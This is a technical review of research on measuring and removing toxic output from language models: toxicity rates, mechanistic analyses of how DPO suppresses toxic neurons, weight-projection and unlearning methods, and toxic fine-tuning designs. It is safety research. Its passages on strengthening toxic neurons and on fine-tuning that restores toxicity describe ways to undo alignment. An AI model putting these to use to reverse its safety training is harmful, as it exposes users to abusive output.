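Base models had an average toxicity score of 0.281. Instruction-tuned and preference-trained models scored about 0.4 standard deviations lower and hardly differed from each other. Jain and colleagues also compared models trained on the same data with four preference methods, including DPO and reinforcement learning, and found nearly the same average toxicity.

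These averages hide large differences between developers. The next table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of ten outputs was toxic, across German, English, Spanish and French combined.

| Model | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 48.1% | 0.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 50.7% | 0.5% |
| Mistral-7B, version 0.1 | 46.0% | 34.4% |

A later aligned Mistral model, version 0.2, still had a rate of 23.6%, and OLMo-7B-Instruct had 32.0%. All of these models are now old, but the comparison is still useful because they were tested with the same prompts and the same scorer. Aligned models evidently range from those with almost nothing left to remove on this test to those that kept most of their original toxicity.

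Toxicity also varies by language. The three multilingual models that Jain and colleagues compared were most toxic in Hindi and Czech and least toxic in Russian and Dutch. For Aya-101, an open model built for many languages, the toxicity rate per prompt was 34% in the languages with the most training text and 39% in those with the least. But the largest Bloomz model they tested was least toxic in the middle group, at 29%, compared with 34% and 42% in the other two. Jain and colleagues suspect that developers do too little safety training outside English. Perspective's errors may also differ by language, since earlier research found it biased against German text.

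Alignment largely stopped models from matching the tone of abusive prompts, even if it didn't stop every toxic output. This goes against the view that much toxicity remains. In base models, the toxicity of the continuation correlated strongly with that of the prompt (0.65), but in aligned models given highly toxic prompts, the correlation was below 0.2.

### Reasoning models

More recent evidence concerns reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers usually make these by training an aligned model further on mathematics, code or similar tasks. Kini and colleagues compared reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with the aligned models from which they were trained.

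The tests used 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts in chat format. The user's message asked the model to continue the text in about 150 words. It followed a system prompt, a standing instruction that sets how the model should behave. A benign system prompt described a helpful assistant, an adversarial one told the model to swear and offend, and a non-toxic one forbade toxic content. Perspective scored only the final answer, not the reasoning before it.

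The table shows average toxicity scores, multiplied by 100. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning rewards it for good ones, and distillation trains it on the output of a stronger model.

| Model type | Benign system prompt | Non-toxic system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned, before reasoning training | 17.7 | 13.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 41.9 | 40.9 |
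| After reinforcement learning | 31.4 | 20.9 |
| After distillation | 20.3 | 13.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning also caused the largest increase under the adversarial system prompts.

A one-sentence instruction to avoid toxic content lowered the original aligned models' average toxicity score by about a quarter, so these models could still be made less toxic. After supervised fine-tuning, the same instruction barely helped. Reasoning training can unintentionally bring toxicity back, as can the harmless fine-tuning that Hawkins and colleagues studied. Models trained this way would be a realistic test for detoxification, since their toxicity comes from a normal step in development.

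The ranking of the training methods is uncertain because each row averages only a few models and the rows cover different model sizes. Kini and colleagues suggest that toxicity rises because the further training moves the model far from its aligned version. For models with 1.5 billion parameters and benign system prompts, they measured a KL divergence between the two versions of 474 after supervised fine-tuning, 357 after distillation and 346 after reinforcement learning. The figure for supervised fine-tuning fits this explanation, but the other two don't, since distillation moved the model slightly further than reinforcement learning did and yet added much less toxicity. Kini and colleagues call this analysis diagnostic rather than causal.

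### Why published rates range from under 1% to 89%

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct appears in several of these experiments, with wildly different results.

| Source | Prompts | Outputs per prompt | Scorer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | 30,000 from all of RealToxicityPrompts | 1 | Detoxify | Under 1% of outputs |
| Hawkins and colleagues | 2,400, nearly half of them severe | 1, at temperature 0 | Hate-speech classifier | 4.1% of outputs |
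| *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* | 4,000 from ToxiGen | Not stated | Perspective | 39.5% of outputs |
| Ko and colleagues | Challenging subset | 25 | Perspective | 89.2% of prompts |

The choice of prompts probably matters most. With the same scorer and threshold, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had a toxicity rate of 9.2% on ParaDetox and 33.7% on ToxiGen. The ToxiGen prompts printed in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* are lists of statements about one group of people. If the statements are hateful, the obvious continuation is another hateful statement. Jain and colleagues found that messages real users had sent to ChatGPT drew less toxicity than web documents did.

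The share of prompts that elicit toxic text also depends on how many outputs are sampled for each prompt. Hawkins and colleagues measured a rate of 4.1%. If every prompt were equally likely to elicit toxic text, 65% of prompts would produce at least one toxic output in 25 independent samples.

The effect of prompt format is harder to isolate. Ko and colleagues set the model a plain continuation task, apparently without a chat template, and the ToxiGen experiment also asked for continuations. Half a sentence looks unlike the conversations used in safety training, and continuing it leaves no natural point at which to refuse. A chat template gives the model a separate turn in which it can decline. Format may therefore help explain why Hawkins and colleagues found Llama-2-7B-Chat toxic on 6.3% of prompts with one output per prompt, while Jain and colleagues found it toxic on only 0.7% with ten.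 Sampling more outputs would have raised the second figure, because each prompt had more chances to produce a toxic one. The prompts and classifiers also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to format. Chat format also doesn't eliminate toxicity, as the reasoning study demonstrates.

Results also differ by scorer, since Perspective often counts untargeted swearing that the hate-speech classifier ignores. An average score is also easy to mistake for a rate. The 17.7 that Kini and colleagues report for aligned models under a benign system prompt is an average of 0.177 on Perspective's scale. If that is a plain average over outputs, anywhere from none to 35% of them could have reached 0.5. Kini and colleagues describe the measure only as a continuous toxicity score and don't state how many outputs they drew per prompt in the toxicity test. If they used the worst output for each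 prompt, the number drawn would also affect the result.

Output length can also distort toxicity scores. In the multilingual test, the smallest Bloomz model had the lowest average toxicity of the three multilingual models compared, but its outputs averaged 96 characters, against 524 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Jain and colleagues suspect that it scored well because its answers were short and poor.

A rate under 1% on a broad sample of prompts and a rate of 89% under repeated provocation can both be correct for the same model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produces enough toxic output to test a detoxification method, as long as the researcher accepts hostile prompts. At a toxicity rate of 8.5% per output, detecting a halving takes only about 510 outputs from each version of the model.

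### What further detoxification costs

Detoxification usually reduces fluency. On the challenging prompts, SASA raised the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 5.3 to 7.2. On non-toxic prompts, it cut the toxicity rate per prompt from 19.0% to 2.1% but raised perplexity from 5.1 to 7.6. The perplexity of GPT-2 Large rose more, from 6.6 to 12.1. Ko and colleagues give no perplexity for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the effect on fluency is unknown for their main result on an aligned model. A run with Llama-2-7B took only slightly longer with SASA, at 3.1 hours instead of 2.9.

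Reducing toxicity further quickly raises perplexity. When Ko and colleagues combined SASA with a ban on 403 words, expected maximum toxicity for Llama-2-7B fell from 0.43 to 0.18, but perplexity jumped to 19.7.

Self-reflective detoxification raised perplexity in three of its four models, but this increase is harder to interpret. The untreated Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a perplexity of 1.85, so low that the model was probably repeating itself. In one printed example, it restates the same insult about Native Americans for several sentences. The rise to 4.44 after detoxification could partly reflect less repetition. The training did not reduce MMLU accuracy in any of the four models.

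Neither SASA's tests nor those in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* measure how varied the outputs are. Steering every output towards the safest tokens could make a model's answers to the same prompt more alike, and perplexity wouldn't reveal this, because repetitive text is easy to predict.

The methods may also steer models away from harmless text, particularly dialect and quotation. Ko and colleagues built SASA's boundary by putting all of the nearly 600,000 comments with a toxicity rating above zero in the toxic group, so a comment with a very low rating counts the same as a slur. Toxicity scorers already overrate the toxicity of African American English and of text that names minorities. A boundary this strict could make models less likely to produce either, but Ko and colleagues did not test for that.

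Ko and colleagues include an example in which the prompt reports a musician's apology and stops just as he describes his past self. Under SASA, Llama-2-7B completed the quotation with "douchebag" and added that he was trying to change. Perspective rated this as toxic, which Ko and colleagues call debatable. The model would have had to misquote the apology to get a perfect score.

Rewriting carries a similar risk. In self-reflective detoxification, the model is instructed to use positive language that focuses on growth, and one of the examples it is given turns a remark that a man is weak into praise for his efforts to build resilience. Such a change would ruin a witness statement or a villain's dialogue. The method also depends on the model's ability to identify toxic text, which was much better on ToxiGen's machine-written statements than on ImplicitHate's real tweets. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct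 had an AUC of 0.93 on ToxiGen but only 0.69 on ImplicitHate, where 1 is perfect classification and 0.5 is chance. A model that rewrites whatever it classifies as toxic would probably make many more mistakes with human writing than the ToxiGen results suggest.

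## The view that alignment suppresses toxicity without removing it

A third view concerns a model's weights rather than the toxicity rate of its outputs. On this view, preference training teaches a model to avoid abusive text but leaves in place the parts of the network that produce it, so an aligned model has much left to remove even when its outputs are clean. The main evidence comes from researchers who located those parts and checked what training did to them.

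### Finding toxic directions in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, worked mainly with GPT-2 Medium, a model from 2019 with 355 million parameters, and repeated the analysis on Llama-2-7B. For each token, such a model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, to which every layer adds something. Part of each addition comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens. The rest comes from a feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time and adds

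$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream, and each neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The key vector determines, through the activation function $f$, how active the neuron is on a given text, and the neuron then adds its value vector to $x$. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each, so it has about 98,000 value vectors.

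Adding a value vector $v_i$ scaled by its activation $m_i$ multiplies the relative probability of each token $w$ by $\exp(m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i)$, where $e_w$ is the token's embedding. When $e_w \cdot v_i = 1$, an activation of 1 makes the token 2.7 times as likely relative to a token the vector doesn't affect, and an activation of $-0.1$ makes it about 10% less likely. Ranking the vocabulary by $e_w \cdot v_i$ therefore shows which tokens the vector promotes.

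Lee and colleagues first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input. They ran 561,808 online comments with toxicity labels through GPT-2, averaged the final-layer residual stream over each comment, and fitted a vector $W$ that separates toxic comments from the rest. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly.

They then looked for value vectors that point the same way as $W$, using cosine similarity, which runs from $-1$ for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. Many of the closest matches promote swearwords. Others promote milder insults, such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant" for one vector and "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward" for another. They also applied singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, to the top 128 vectors. This gave one general direction for insults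 and two for sexual language.

To check that these directions cause toxic output, Lee and colleagues subtracted a multiple of one of them from the final layer while GPT-2 was generating text. They used 1,199 prompts from the challenging subset of RealToxicityPrompts and scored the results with Perspective. They chose the size of each subtraction so that perplexity on Wikipedia text came close to that of a DPO-trained version, which the table includes for comparison.

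| GPT-2 Medium | Toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Minus the probe direction | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| Minus one toxic value vector | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| Minus the main direction of the 128 vectors | 0.268 | 23.5 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |

Subtracting a single vector removed a third of the toxicity, so the directions clearly influence what GPT-2 writes.

### What preference training changed

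For the DPO training, Lee and colleagues built 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences. The preferred continuation in each pair was GPT-2's own most likely one. They produced the rejected one by using the probe to steer GPT-2 towards toxic text. Training stopped improving after about 6,700 pairs.

DPO cut the toxicity score by more than half while barely changing the weights. Every part of the network, including the toxic value vectors and their keys, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its pre-DPO version. But the toxic neurons were much less active on the same prompts.

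Lee and colleagues traced the drop to a consistent offset in the residual stream. Small changes in the earlier layers add up to this offset, which moves the stream out of the region where the toxic keys respond. Most value vectors in those layers had moved in the opposite direction, but they still contribute to the offset because GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive neuron a value slightly below zero instead of exactly zero. Multiplying a value vector by this negative number reverses the effect of its change, so thousands of nearly inactive neurons each push the stream slightly away from the toxic region.

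DPO also lowered Llama-2-7B's toxicity score, from 0.359 to 0.138, again with almost no change in the weights, but Lee and colleagues did not find the distributed offset in this model. Llama 2 has gates, extra components that scale each neuron's output up or down, and after DPO these had largely switched off the toxic neurons.

Lee and colleagues suspect that the weights change so little because DPO penalises departures from the starting model. In their account, DPO bypasses the toxic vectors and leaves the model able to write toxic text. To test this, they strengthened a handful of toxic neurons in the DPO-trained GPT-2, and its toxicity score returned to its level before DPO. A comparable change to Llama 2 reversed less than half of DPO's reduction in toxicity, so the most convincing demonstration comes from GPT-2, the smaller and older model.

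Both models also differ greatly from current aligned releases. Lee and colleagues gave pretrained models one short round of DPO on artificial pairs, whereas developers train in several stages on far more varied data. They also used the probe to help generate the toxic half of the pairs, so training probably acted more strongly along the probe's direction than it would have with abuse written by people.

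### The dispute over toxic neurons

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Medium and three newer pretrained models, using the same training pairs. They confirmed that value vectors before and after DPO have a cosine similarity of 0.99. But they dispute the claim that DPO works mainly by reducing the activation of a small set of toxic neurons.

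They tested this with activation patching. In the model from before DPO, they fixed the activations of chosen neurons at their average values after DPO and changed nothing else. The "toxic neurons" are the 256 whose value vectors best match the probe. If they explained DPO's effect, patching them would reproduce most of it. The table gives average Detoxify scores on the challenging prompts.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched |
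|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

Patching the toxic neurons reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral and about 3% in Llama and Gemma. An earlier paper from the same group, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (2024), had attributed 31.8% of DPO's effect to the toxic neurons. Lee and colleagues' explanation therefore seems to fit newer models less well than GPT-2.

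To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron's contribution along the probe direction fell:

$$\Delta_i = \left(m_i^{\text{before}} v_i^{\text{before}} - m_i^{\text{after}} v_i^{\text{after}}\right)\cdot \frac{W}{\|W\|}$$

Between 52% and 58% of all neurons contributed less toxicity after DPO, and the others contributed more. Total toxicity fell because the reductions slightly outweighed the increases.

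Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell after DPO into four groups, according to whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. DPO lowered activations where the vector points towards toxicity and raised them where it points away. Patching all four groups reduced toxicity nearly as much as DPO did in Llama and Gemma, and reduced it more than DPO in the other two models.

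That success is partly due to how Yang and colleagues chose the neurons. The four groups consist of neurons they picked because their contribution to toxicity had fallen, and the patch leaves out all those whose contribution had risen, so failure would have been surprising. The poor result from the 256 toxic neurons is more informative, since it could easily have been good.

They also edited the activations directly, without DPO. Changing about half of the neurons by 1% each, in the direction set by the probe, gave the same toxicity score as DPO in Llama and a lower one in the other three models. But the text then matched real Wikipedia sentences less well. In Llama, the F1 score for overlapping words fell from 0.225 to 0.196, whereas DPO lowered it only to 0.221.

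The correction strengthens the case for suppression in one respect. Yang and colleagues conclude that harmful capabilities are "thinly masked", and that a small disturbance anywhere in the network could bring them back. The rise in toxicity after harmless fine-tuning fits this. But a random disturbance would probably push as many neurons away from toxicity as towards it, so the experiment doesn't show that every disturbance would bring harmful capabilities back.

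### Projecting toxicity out of the weights

If training goes around the toxic directions, a researcher could try deleting them. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *DeTox*, did this without any training, by editing the value vectors. They assumed that toxicity occupies a subspace, a small set of directions, and that they could find it by comparing toxic sentences with harmless partners. For pair $i$, the embeddings at one layer are

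$$x_i^+ = a^+\mu + Bf_i + \tilde B\tilde f_i + u_i^+, \qquad x_i^- = a^-\mu + \tilde B\tilde f_i + u_i^-$$

where the plus sign marks the toxic sentence. The vector $\mu$ stands for very common words, $\tilde B\tilde f_i$ for the topic that the two sentences share, and $u_i$ for noise. Only the toxic sentence has the component $Bf_i$, and the columns of $B$ span the toxic subspace.

Subtracting one embedding from the other cancels the topic. Uppaal and colleagues then take out whatever lies along $\mu$, so that the edit doesn't damage the handling of ordinary words. Toxic content and noise remain. An SVD of these differences over all pairs gives the directions $t_1, \dots, t_k$ that account for most of them, and the edit deletes those directions from the value weights $W_V$:

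$$W_V^{\text{edited}} = \left(I - \sum_{j=1}^{k} t_j t_j^\top\right) W_V$$

In two dimensions, if the toxic direction is $(1, 0)$, the edit changes a value vector $(3, 4)$ to $(0, 4)$. No feed-forward neuron in that layer can then add anything along the deleted directions, however active it is.

The result depends heavily on the number of directions $k$. In GPT-2, with 500 pairs, the top two directions corresponded to swearwords, but the third corresponded to words such as "disclaimer" and "opinion" and the fourth to "nation" and "globalization", so deleting all four would have damaged ordinary political vocabulary.

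Uppaal and colleagues also compared DeTox with DPO. In a simplified one-layer model, the first DPO step changes the weights by an average of much the same differences between toxic and harmless text that DeTox uses. They therefore describe DeTox as a denoised version of a single DPO step. If the comparison holds for full networks, training and editing initially have the same target and differ mainly in that DPO stops after a small change, while the projection reduces the target to zero.

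Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, argue that neither single vectors nor separate subspaces for each layer capture the toxicity. Deleting the 500 most toxic value vectors lowered the toxicity score on the challenging prompts by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B-Base. They conclude that a model can rebuild the deleted vectors by combining vectors that look harmless.

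This is possible because GPT-2 Medium's residual stream has only 1,024 dimensions and about 97,800 value vectors remain after the deletion, so some combination of them can almost certainly produce any direction. Negative activations make this easier. Duan and colleagues found vectors that promote harmless words when their neuron's activation is positive and swearwords when it is negative. The small drop in toxicity doesn't establish that the model combines vectors in this way, because it would also occur if toxicity came from thousands of mildly toxic vectors or from attention, neither of which the deletion touched. The result also depends on the choice of neurons and prompts, since selective pruning almost eliminated GPT-2 Large's toxicity on one mild prompt.

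Duan and colleagues' method, GLOSS, builds one subspace for the whole network. It collects candidate directions from every layer, much as DeTox does, and lists the tokens each direction promotes most. It then keeps the directions with an unusually high share of tokens from a list of bad words, merges them into a few main directions, and deletes those from the feed-forward layers. The table gives average Detoxify scores on RealToxicityPrompts. ProFS is a later version of DeTox.

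| Model | Unmodified | DPO | ProFS | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-base | 0.452 | 0.392 | 0.317 | 0.253 |
| Qwen3-14B-base | 0.469 | 0.292 | 0.227 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 | 0.275 | 0.296 | 0.245 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.424 | 0.291 | 0.231 | 0.228 |

In a control experiment, deleting the same number of random directions left toxicity almost unchanged and still made the text worse, which supports the choice of directions. GLOSS raised perplexity modestly, from 9.7 to 11.2 in Llama and from 15.8 to 17.4 in Gemma.

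The comparison with DPO is less convincing, because Duan and colleagues trained DPO on only 2,000 pairs. DPO reduced Llama-3.1-8B's toxicity score by 36%, while GLOSS reduced it by 43%. Yang and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on more pairs and reduced the score by 51%, though they scored longer continuations.

The evidence for a subspace shared by all layers also has a weak point. Duan and colleagues took a toxic direction from a middle layer, added a large multiple of it to the average activations of early and late layers, and found that the nearest words changed from neutral ones to swearwords. But because the calculation that turns activations into words is linear and identical for every layer, adding enough of any vector will make that vector's words the nearest, whether or not the layer uses it.

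GLOSS is the most direct attempt so far to remove toxicity from the weights, but roughly half of the toxicity score remained in every model in the table. Some of the remaining toxicity may come from attention, which the edit doesn't change. Some may be abuse without swearwords, which is hard to identify from a list of bad words.

### Training several layers at once

In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) use training, but target the internal directions instead of the outputs. They argue that unlearning methods should depend on what is being removed, because a model stores facts and produces abuse in different ways. Facts seem to have fairly stable locations in the network, whereas toxicity is a tendency that shows up across many layers.

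They tested this by taking an objective built for dangerous knowledge, a variant of RMU, and applying it to toxicity. It lowered toxicity by only 2–3%. Their own objective starts with a separate probe for each chosen layer, trained on the activations at the last token of a text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe directions from different layers mostly had a cosine similarity below 0.5, so a direction that marks toxicity in one layer is a poor guide to most others. The forget term is

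$$\mathcal{L}_F = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_F}\left[\sum_{\ell} \left(h^{\ell}_\theta(x) \cdot w^{\ell}\right)^2\right]$$

where $h^\ell_\theta(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for a toxic text $x$, and $w^\ell$ is that layer's probe direction. The term is zero when the activation has no component along the probe. Squaring penalises both signs equally, so training can't lower the loss by pushing the activation far to the non-toxic side. A retain term keeps activations on Wikipedia text pointing the way they did before.

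Atil and colleagues applied the loss to nine layers in each of four models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo3-7B. Toxicity on the challenging prompts fell by 6–24%, depending on the model. They don't make clear whether the reductions are relative or in percentage points, or whether the models were base or aligned. Changing one or two layers of Llama had almost no effect, while changing three or more usually worked better, particularly if they included middle and late layers.

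The gains look smaller once performance on other tasks counts too. Atil and colleagues multiply the non-toxic share by MMLU accuracy, corrected for guessing:

$$S = (1 - \text{toxicity}) \cdot \frac{\text{MMLU} - 0.25}{0.75}$$

Llama's combined score rose from 0.34 to 0.43, but the other three models gained only 0.02 or 0.03. Atil and colleagues list Mistral as one of the two models that improved most, yet its combined score rose only from 0.32 to 0.34, so some of that improvement probably came with lower accuracy on MMLU.

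The training curves raise a doubt about what the method removes. In Olmo and Qwen, the forget loss for some late layers rose sharply during training, so toxic text had a larger component along those probes at the end than at the start. Toxicity still fell, so the drop can't be due to the loss of the signal the method was meant to erase, at least in those models. The probes also stay fixed during training, so a model could satisfy the loss by representing toxicity along a different direction. A new probe trained on the finished model would detect that, but Atil and colleagues report neither such a probe nor a relearning test. Their probes and toxicity scorer are also both based on the TRuST dataset, so a second scorer would make the result more secure.

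### What an unchanged vector proves

The argument for suppression is that the toxic vectors survive alignment, so the toxic behaviour does too. The survival of the vectors is well supported, since Lee and colleagues and Yang and colleagues found it in five different models, but the inference from vectors to behaviour is much weaker.

A surviving value vector shows that a model can still produce certain words, but not that it is disposed to use them against anyone. A model needs a vector that promotes swearwords to quote an angry witness, and something similar to recognise an insult in a message it has to moderate. The vector that promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward" would help it finish a news report about a politician's resignation. Even a perfectly detoxified model would still represent these words, and two of the methods that detoxify aligned models, SASA and self-reflective detoxification,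 work only because the model can distinguish toxic text from harmless text.

High cosine similarity between the old and new weights is also weak evidence that a behaviour has survived. After DPO, GPT-2's weights were nearly identical to the old ones throughout the network, yet its toxicity score had fallen by more than half. Very small changes in weights can evidently change behaviour a lot, so the size of the change is a poor guide to whether the behaviour is gone.

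The strengthening experiment is better evidence because it changed the output, but strengthening toxic neurons can also add toxicity that was never suppressed. When Duan and colleagues multiplied the positive activations of toxic neurons by ten in an untouched Qwen3 model, its toxicity rose quickly. GPT-2's score returned to 0.458, close to the original 0.453, but this could reflect a similar amount of new toxicity. Comparing the original and strengthened models prompt by prompt would help to settle this, because if the old behaviour had returned, both should be abusive on the same prompts.

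One result does favour the suppression view. Strengthening the toxic neurons left perplexity on Wikipedia text unchanged, at 23.3, whereas a model that swore in all contexts would have predicted encyclopedia articles much worse. The neurons therefore still seem to respond selectively to prompts like those that used to produce abuse. If so, the model has kept part of the link between those prompts and abusive replies as well as the toxic vocabulary, and that link is close to what people mean by a behaviour.

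Suppression is therefore the better description for GPT-2 Medium, though only after a light round of training. In Llama 2, strengthening brought back less than half of the toxicity, so either DPO changed more than the gates or the intervention missed some of the neurons involved. These experiments give a reason to suspect suppression in the aligned models that developers release, but they don't measure it in those models.

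A suitable control would be a model that has learned abusive words but not abusive behaviour, such as one trained on text that defines and discusses insults without using them in earnest. If strengthening the same kind of neurons made that model just as abusive, the experiment would be detecting vocabulary. If the DPO-trained model became abusive much more easily, the difference would measure how much of the abusive behaviour remained after DPO training.

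## Why experiments start from a model fine-tuned on toxic prompts

Nobody knows exactly which training texts made a released model toxic, or how it would behave without them. Some researchers avoid this problem by training harmful behaviour into a model themselves and then trying to remove it. Others fine-tune a copy of a model on toxic text, but use that copy only to detoxify the original. The two designs are easy to confuse because papers using either one report a very high toxicity rate for the fine-tuned model.

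### How the design works

The full experiment has five steps:

1. Take a released model and measure its toxicity rate on a fixed set of prompts.
2. Fine-tune it on toxic prompts and replies, together with some harmless examples. This produces the toxic starting model.
3. Measure the toxicity rate again on the same prompts.
4. Apply the unlearning method, with the toxic examples as the forget set and the harmless ones as the retain set.
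5. Measure the toxicity rate once more, and check that the model still writes fluently and does well on other tasks.

The most practical reason for the extra training is that a high toxicity rate leaves room to measure an effect with far fewer outputs.

Fine-tuning also gives the toxicity a known cause. If the toxicity rate rises from 1% to 60%, the fine-tuning must be responsible, because nothing else about the model has changed. The researcher also has every toxic example used in fine-tuning, so the forget set is exact. When the toxicity comes from pretraining, researchers have to use similar text instead, as Atil and colleagues did with the toxic sentences in ParaDetox, which the models may or may not have seen.

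Finally, researchers can compare the result with the released model, which shows how the model behaved before the toxic fine-tuning. They can also fine-tune the released model on the retain set alone to get the reference model that the strict definition of unlearning requires. This takes far less compute than repeating pretraining.

### How much of the added toxicity is gone

Suppose a released model writes toxic text 1% of the time. Fine-tuning raises this to 60%, and unlearning then lowers it to 4%. Fine-tuning added 59 percentage points and unlearning took away 56, so the share of the added toxicity that unlearning has undone is

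$$F = \frac{p_{\text{toxic}} - p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{toxic}} - p_{\text{original}}} = \frac{60-4}{60-1} \approx 0.95$$

The model has recovered 95%, but it is still four times as toxic as it was before fine-tuning. The fraction also depends on how toxic fine-tuning made the model. If fine-tuning had raised the rate only to 10%, the same final rate of 4% would give $F = 6/9$, or 67%. A method can therefore score higher because it started from a more toxic model, so a paper should report all three rates.

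If the final rate is below 1%, $F$ is greater than 1. The method may have reduced the toxicity that the released model already had. The result could also be due to chance, since a model that still had a toxicity rate of 1% would produce no toxic text in 200 outputs about 13% of the time ($0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$). Or unlearning may have broken the model. A model that printed only blank lines would have $F = 60/59$, the highest possible value in this example.

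Under the strict definition of unlearning, a toxicity rate well below the reference model's is an error, but most people would welcome the lower rate as long as the model still worked.

The released model isn't always the right comparison, though. In Hawkins and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on harmless data alone brought Gemma-2-2B to a rate of 6.0%. If the retain set in the example had a similar effect, the reference model would be at about 6%, and an unlearned model at 4% would already be below it.

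### Harmful examples discovered after training

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Unlearning*, used this design with the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. They wanted to simulate a developer who fine-tunes a model on a dataset, later discovers that some of the examples are harmful, and needs the model to forget them. They were not compensating for aligned models having too little toxicity to work with.

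Their method puts a floor under gradient ascent, as NPO does, but with a different formula. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to a token in a harmful answer, they replace the gradient ascent loss with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UCE}} = -\log\left(1 - (1-\epsilon)\,p\right)$$

averaged over the tokens. The small number $\epsilon$ keeps the loss finite when $p = 1$, and the loss falls to zero as $p$ does. The difference is greatest for tokens that the model has almost forgotten. When $p$ is 1%, gradient ascent still pushes down the token's raw score (the number from which the model computes its probability) with 99% of its full strength. The new loss pushes with about 1%.

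Forgetting can also conflict with keeping the model useful. Pan and colleagues use one loss for forgetting, one for accuracy on the retain set and one for staying close to the model's earlier predictions. When they added such losses together under gradient ascent, about 20% of the updates worked against forgetting and 22% against staying close to the earlier predictions. Their method takes the gradient of each loss, which is the direction that increases it fastest, and removes the part that lies along the other two gradients. It then moves the weights against the average of what remains, and a small enough step lowers all three losses.

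The table gives their main results. The harmful rate is the share of answers that a classifier labelled harmful. The fluency measure is similar to perplexity on the retain set, so lower is better.

| Llama 3 8B | Harmful rate | Toxicity score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 79.18% | 0.095 | 1.754 |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set alone | 53.92% | 0.058 | 1.889 |
| Gradient ascent, losses added together | 5.46% | 0.019 | 1.883 |
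| Gradient ascent, projected away from the retain gradients | 3.68% | 0.016 | 4.490 |
| Pan and colleagues' method | 3.45% | 0.007 | 1.689 |

Their method has the lowest harmful rate and the best fluency in the table. Its advantage over simply adding the losses is about two percentage points. Pan and colleagues don't state how many prompts they tested, so it is hard to judge how reliable that difference is.

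Pan and colleagues take the 53.92% harmful rate after retraining on harmless data as evidence that such retraining isn't enough and that a model needs active unlearning. But they define success as behaving like a model that never encountered the forget set. If they fine-tuned the released checkpoint afresh, as their description of "refinetuning the model from scratch" suggests, then the retrained model never encountered the forget set, and 53.92% should be the target by their own definition.

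With the retrained model as the reference, the forget set had added about 25 percentage points to the harmful rate, and the method removed 76. The recovery fraction is

$$F = \frac{79.18 - 3.45}{79.18 - 53.92} \approx 3.0$$

About two-thirds of the reduction was therefore in harmful answers that the model would have given even without the forget set. This is good for safety, but the unlearned model is far from the reference model.

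Pan and colleagues seem to have started from a base model rather than an aligned one. They call their model only "LLama3-8b", whereas Meta's name for the aligned version includes the word "Instruct". Yao and colleagues also measured a harmful rate of 54% for unmodified Llama-2-7B on prompts from the same dataset, almost the same as the rate for the retrained Llama 3. This evidence isn't conclusive, because fine-tuning can weaken an aligned model's safety training, and Pan and colleagues don't report the harmful rate of the released checkpoint. If they did start from a base model, their experiment provides no evidence about how hard it is to improve an aligned one.

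Like other results on PKU-SafeRLHF, this one has little to do with abusive language. Before unlearning, 79% of the answers were harmful, but the average toxicity score was only 0.095.

### Toxic models as tools

In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, by Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), the toxic model has a different role. They fine-tune a copy of a model on toxic text, work out how its weights changed, and apply the opposite change to the original. If $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_{\text{toxic}}$ for those of the toxic copy, the detoxified model is

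$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 - \lambda\left(\theta_{\text{toxic}} - \theta_0\right)$$

The difference in brackets is called a task vector, and $\lambda$ sets how far to move the weights in the opposite direction. If toxic fine-tuning raises a weight from 2.0 to 2.3, then with $\lambda = 0.5$ the new weight is 1.85. The researchers choose $\lambda$ by testing several values on held-out data. The method relies on a rough symmetry. If a change to the weights makes a model more toxic, the opposite change should make it less toxic.

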